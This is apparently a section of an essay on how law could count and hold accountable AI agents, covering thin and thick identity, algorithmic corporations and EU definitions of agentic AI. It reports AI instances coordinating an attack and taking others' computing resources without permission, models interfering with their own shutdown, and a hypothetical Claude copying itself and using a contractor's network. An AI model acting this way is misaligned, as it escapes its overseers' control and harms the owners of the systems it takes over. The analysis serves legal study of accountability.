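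### Thin and thick identity

The number of agents that attacked Hugging Face depends on what counts as an agent. There were 700 if each instance counts, two if each model they ran on counts, one if the group was an agent, and none if instances are only tools. A court that wanted to punish the agent responsible would have to choose among these answers.

*How to Count AIs*, a March 2026 paper by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, separates two problems. *Thin* identity means connecting each thing an AI system does to a human or company that is answerable for it, much as banks check who their customers are. *Thick* identity means dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can aim rewards and penalties at the right ones.

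The paper opens with a story set in 2030. A man lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, improve his home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from several other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents tell the man that his network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Nobody can say which AI system decided to do this, and some of the systems involved no longer exist. The original Claude and its copies might be one agent or eighteen.

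With thin identity, we would at least know which people to question. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think this will often not be enough, because people can't foresee or supervise everything their AI systems do. If a Walmart employee commits murder, the law may hold Walmart responsible for some failure, but it also needs a way to deter the employee.

To deter AI systems, the law has to divide them according to their goals. The paper explains this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna will never deter Betty, and the law must treat them as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. To deter these twins, the law must treat them as one agent and punish both.

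For AI instances, the count depends largely on whether their goals are *indexical*. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro usually wants to do it personally, and isn't satisfied if a friend reaches the top. If each instance in July wanted a passing score for itself, the instances were like the first pair of twins, and there were hundreds of agents. If each only wanted as many of them as possible to pass, they were more like the second pair. The evidence is mixed, since some instances took risks for the others and at least one decided the risk was too great.

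Experiments can provide some evidence about this. In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether AI models would interfere with their own shutdown. Models that already interfered did so more when the instructions added that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. *How to Count AIs* takes this to suggest that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But the result may not hold for other models or instructions, and a court could hardly run such an experiment for every assembly that comes before it.

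### A boundary that the law creates

Because looking for coherent goals is difficult, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose that the law create units and let goals form around them. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal person that AI systems run and humans own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it used a secure digital certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could delegate limited permissions to other AI systems.

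This solves the thin problem fairly directly, because every certificate can be traced to owners whose names are on record. It solves the thick problem less directly. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager has a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their resources and fail. Over time, the surviving A-corps should have coherent goals and respond to fines much as companies do.

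On the universalist's view, registering an A-corp picks out a fusion that already exists and gives the systems in it reasons to behave as a single agent. We normally ask whether a group is an agent before deciding how to treat it, but here the treatment is supposed to help make it an agent.

Parts of the July incident fit this picture. PHASEONE10841 handed its work to the successor largely because the successor had a bigger budget, so control followed the resources. Some instances also invented their own version of the certificate when they began to sign messages, but a signature only showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed a name. It did not connect the name to any human. The instances also used computers and accounts that belonged to other people, and an AI system that can take resources without permission has much less reason to protect the property of an A-corp. The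 proposal would therefore depend on good security, and Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

### Defining agentic AI by counting agents

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) accuses two European bodies of defining "agentic AI" by the number of agents involved. It points out that a single model can plan, run code and change a live database, while a group of models that only exchange messages may be able to do very little. The risk comes from the tools a system can use and its freedom to keep acting without approval, not from the number of models. The paper adds that no major law contains a binding definition of agentic AI, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't define it at all.

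The first body is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) describes AI agents as "single systems" that perform tasks and use tools, while agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents". The report adds that most current applications are individual agents and so don't count as agentic AI. The criticism is therefore accurate of this passage. But the report's introduction describes agentic AI as systems that make decisions, act and achieve goals without constant human intervention, which a single agent could do. The report is also a forecast of technology trends, not a legal text.

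The second target is a report that Osmond and Jego attribute to the European Commission and quote as calling agentic AI "a multi-agent system". The European Commission's *Agentic AI* (2026), a web page announcing the report, names the StepUp StartUps Consortium as the report's publisher, so it is doubtful that the wording is the Commission's official position. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites both the report and the web page for a description of an AI *agent* that mentions sequences of actions across different tools in pursuit of goals, but not the number of agents involved. Darous (2026) writes in *Agentic AI*, an article for France's data protection authority, that there is still no universally accepted definition and that an OECD report lists about ten.

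Even so, the criticism identifies a real problem with counting. The EDPS illustrates agentic AI with a medical system of four agents, in which one reads scans, one fetches patient records, one suggests diagnoses, and one coordinates the others. A developer could rebuild this as one agent with three tools. The new system would read the same records and make the same suggestions, but by a strict count of agents it would no longer be agentic AI.

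The July incident shows the opposite difficulty. OpenAI launched the instances as separate agents, so on July 7 they would not have met the definition. A few days later they were distributing tasks among themselves, although nobody had set them up to do so. If special legal duties applied to multi-agent systems, OpenAI would have acquired them unknowingly, at some unclear moment. A definition that refers to several agents also can't be used to decide what counts as one agent, because applying it requires having already counted them.

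### Four things to specify

These difficulties are easier to manage if anyone who classifies or counts AI agents specifies the assembly, the predicate, the threshold and the purpose. The *assembly* includes any files or software that belong to it. The *predicate* is the condition the assembly has to meet, and the *threshold* is how fully it has to meet that condition. We can use the *purpose* to judge whether the other three choices are sensible.

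For the July incident, this produces several different numbers:

| Purpose | Assembly | Predicate | Threshold | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how far the board spread | Instances in the test | Took part in the board | Once | About 1,200 |
| Tracing the successor's influence | Users of the board | Received work that originated with it | One assignment | About 360 |
| Finding out which models need attention | Participants in the attack | Is a model that one of them ran on | One instance | 2 |
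| Deciding whether the whole group could answer for itself | Users plus the board | Has a decision procedure for the whole group | Covers all its projects | 0 |

The 360 comes from applying the sample's rate of 9 in 30 to all 1,200 users. With such a small sample, the real number could easily be 200 or 570. But more data would not make the four rows agree, because they measure different things.

The question "How many agents were there?" therefore has no answer until somebody says what the count is for. The context often makes this clear. When Wijk and colleagues write that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, they obviously mean separate runs. But a count made for one purpose can mislead when it is used for another. One can't conclude from the 1,200 runs that there were 1,200 agents for a court to deter, or from the zero in the last row that the instances didn't act together.

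The law often needs a sharp line where the underlying predicate is vague. If a statute set the limit for joint decisions at 50%, legislators would be stipulating a limit rather than discovering where agency begins, just as they set the age of majority at eighteen without discovering that people mature on that birthday. We can criticize such a limit for being hard to measure or for serving its purpose badly, but not for missing the true boundary of agency, unless agency turns out to be a natural kind or to require consciousness.

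### Does this make responsibility arbitrary or easy to escape?

One might object that if lawmakers choose where one agent ends and another begins, who is to blame depends on an arbitrary choice. Companies could also arrange their systems to stay just below the threshold. If systems count as one agent when they take at least 50% of their decisions together, we should expect many to take 49% together.

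The first worry is much less serious for people than for AI systems. OpenAI launched every instance in the July test, so each action can be traced to the same company whether we count 700 agents, two or none. Thin identity doesn't require us to decide which fusions are agents. People can still dispute how to divide responsibility among a system's developer, the organization that deploys it and the user who instructs it, and the EDPS warns of an accountability gap here. These disputes are about which people controlled what, so a better count of AI agents would not resolve them.

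A stipulated cutoff will still treat some nearly identical cases differently. So do speed limits and tax brackets, which we accept because people can know the limits in advance. Lawmakers can reduce the unfairness by making duties increase gradually, so that a group that takes 49% of its decisions together might need almost as much monitoring as one that takes 51%.

The risk of evasion is more serious, and the twins suggest how to deal with it. If two groups share their goals and resources, the law can treat them as one even if they have separate names and memory files. Tax authorities do something similar with companies that split themselves up to qualify for a small-business rate. The law can also attach different duties to different properties, so a company that divides one large group into twenty small ones might escape a rule about group agents but not a rule about access to medical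 records. However, a rule based on shared goals is harder to apply than one based on counting instances, and judges will sometimes get it wrong.

Naming a predicate and a threshold helps least when a court wants to punish the AI system itself. In the story about the home network, some of the models had shut down months before anyone noticed the offense. A group of instances can also disband before a court has decided whether it was an agent. An A-corp would leave behind property that a court could seize, which is probably the best argument for creating one. Without an A-corp or something like it, the court would have to turn to the people who launched the instances.
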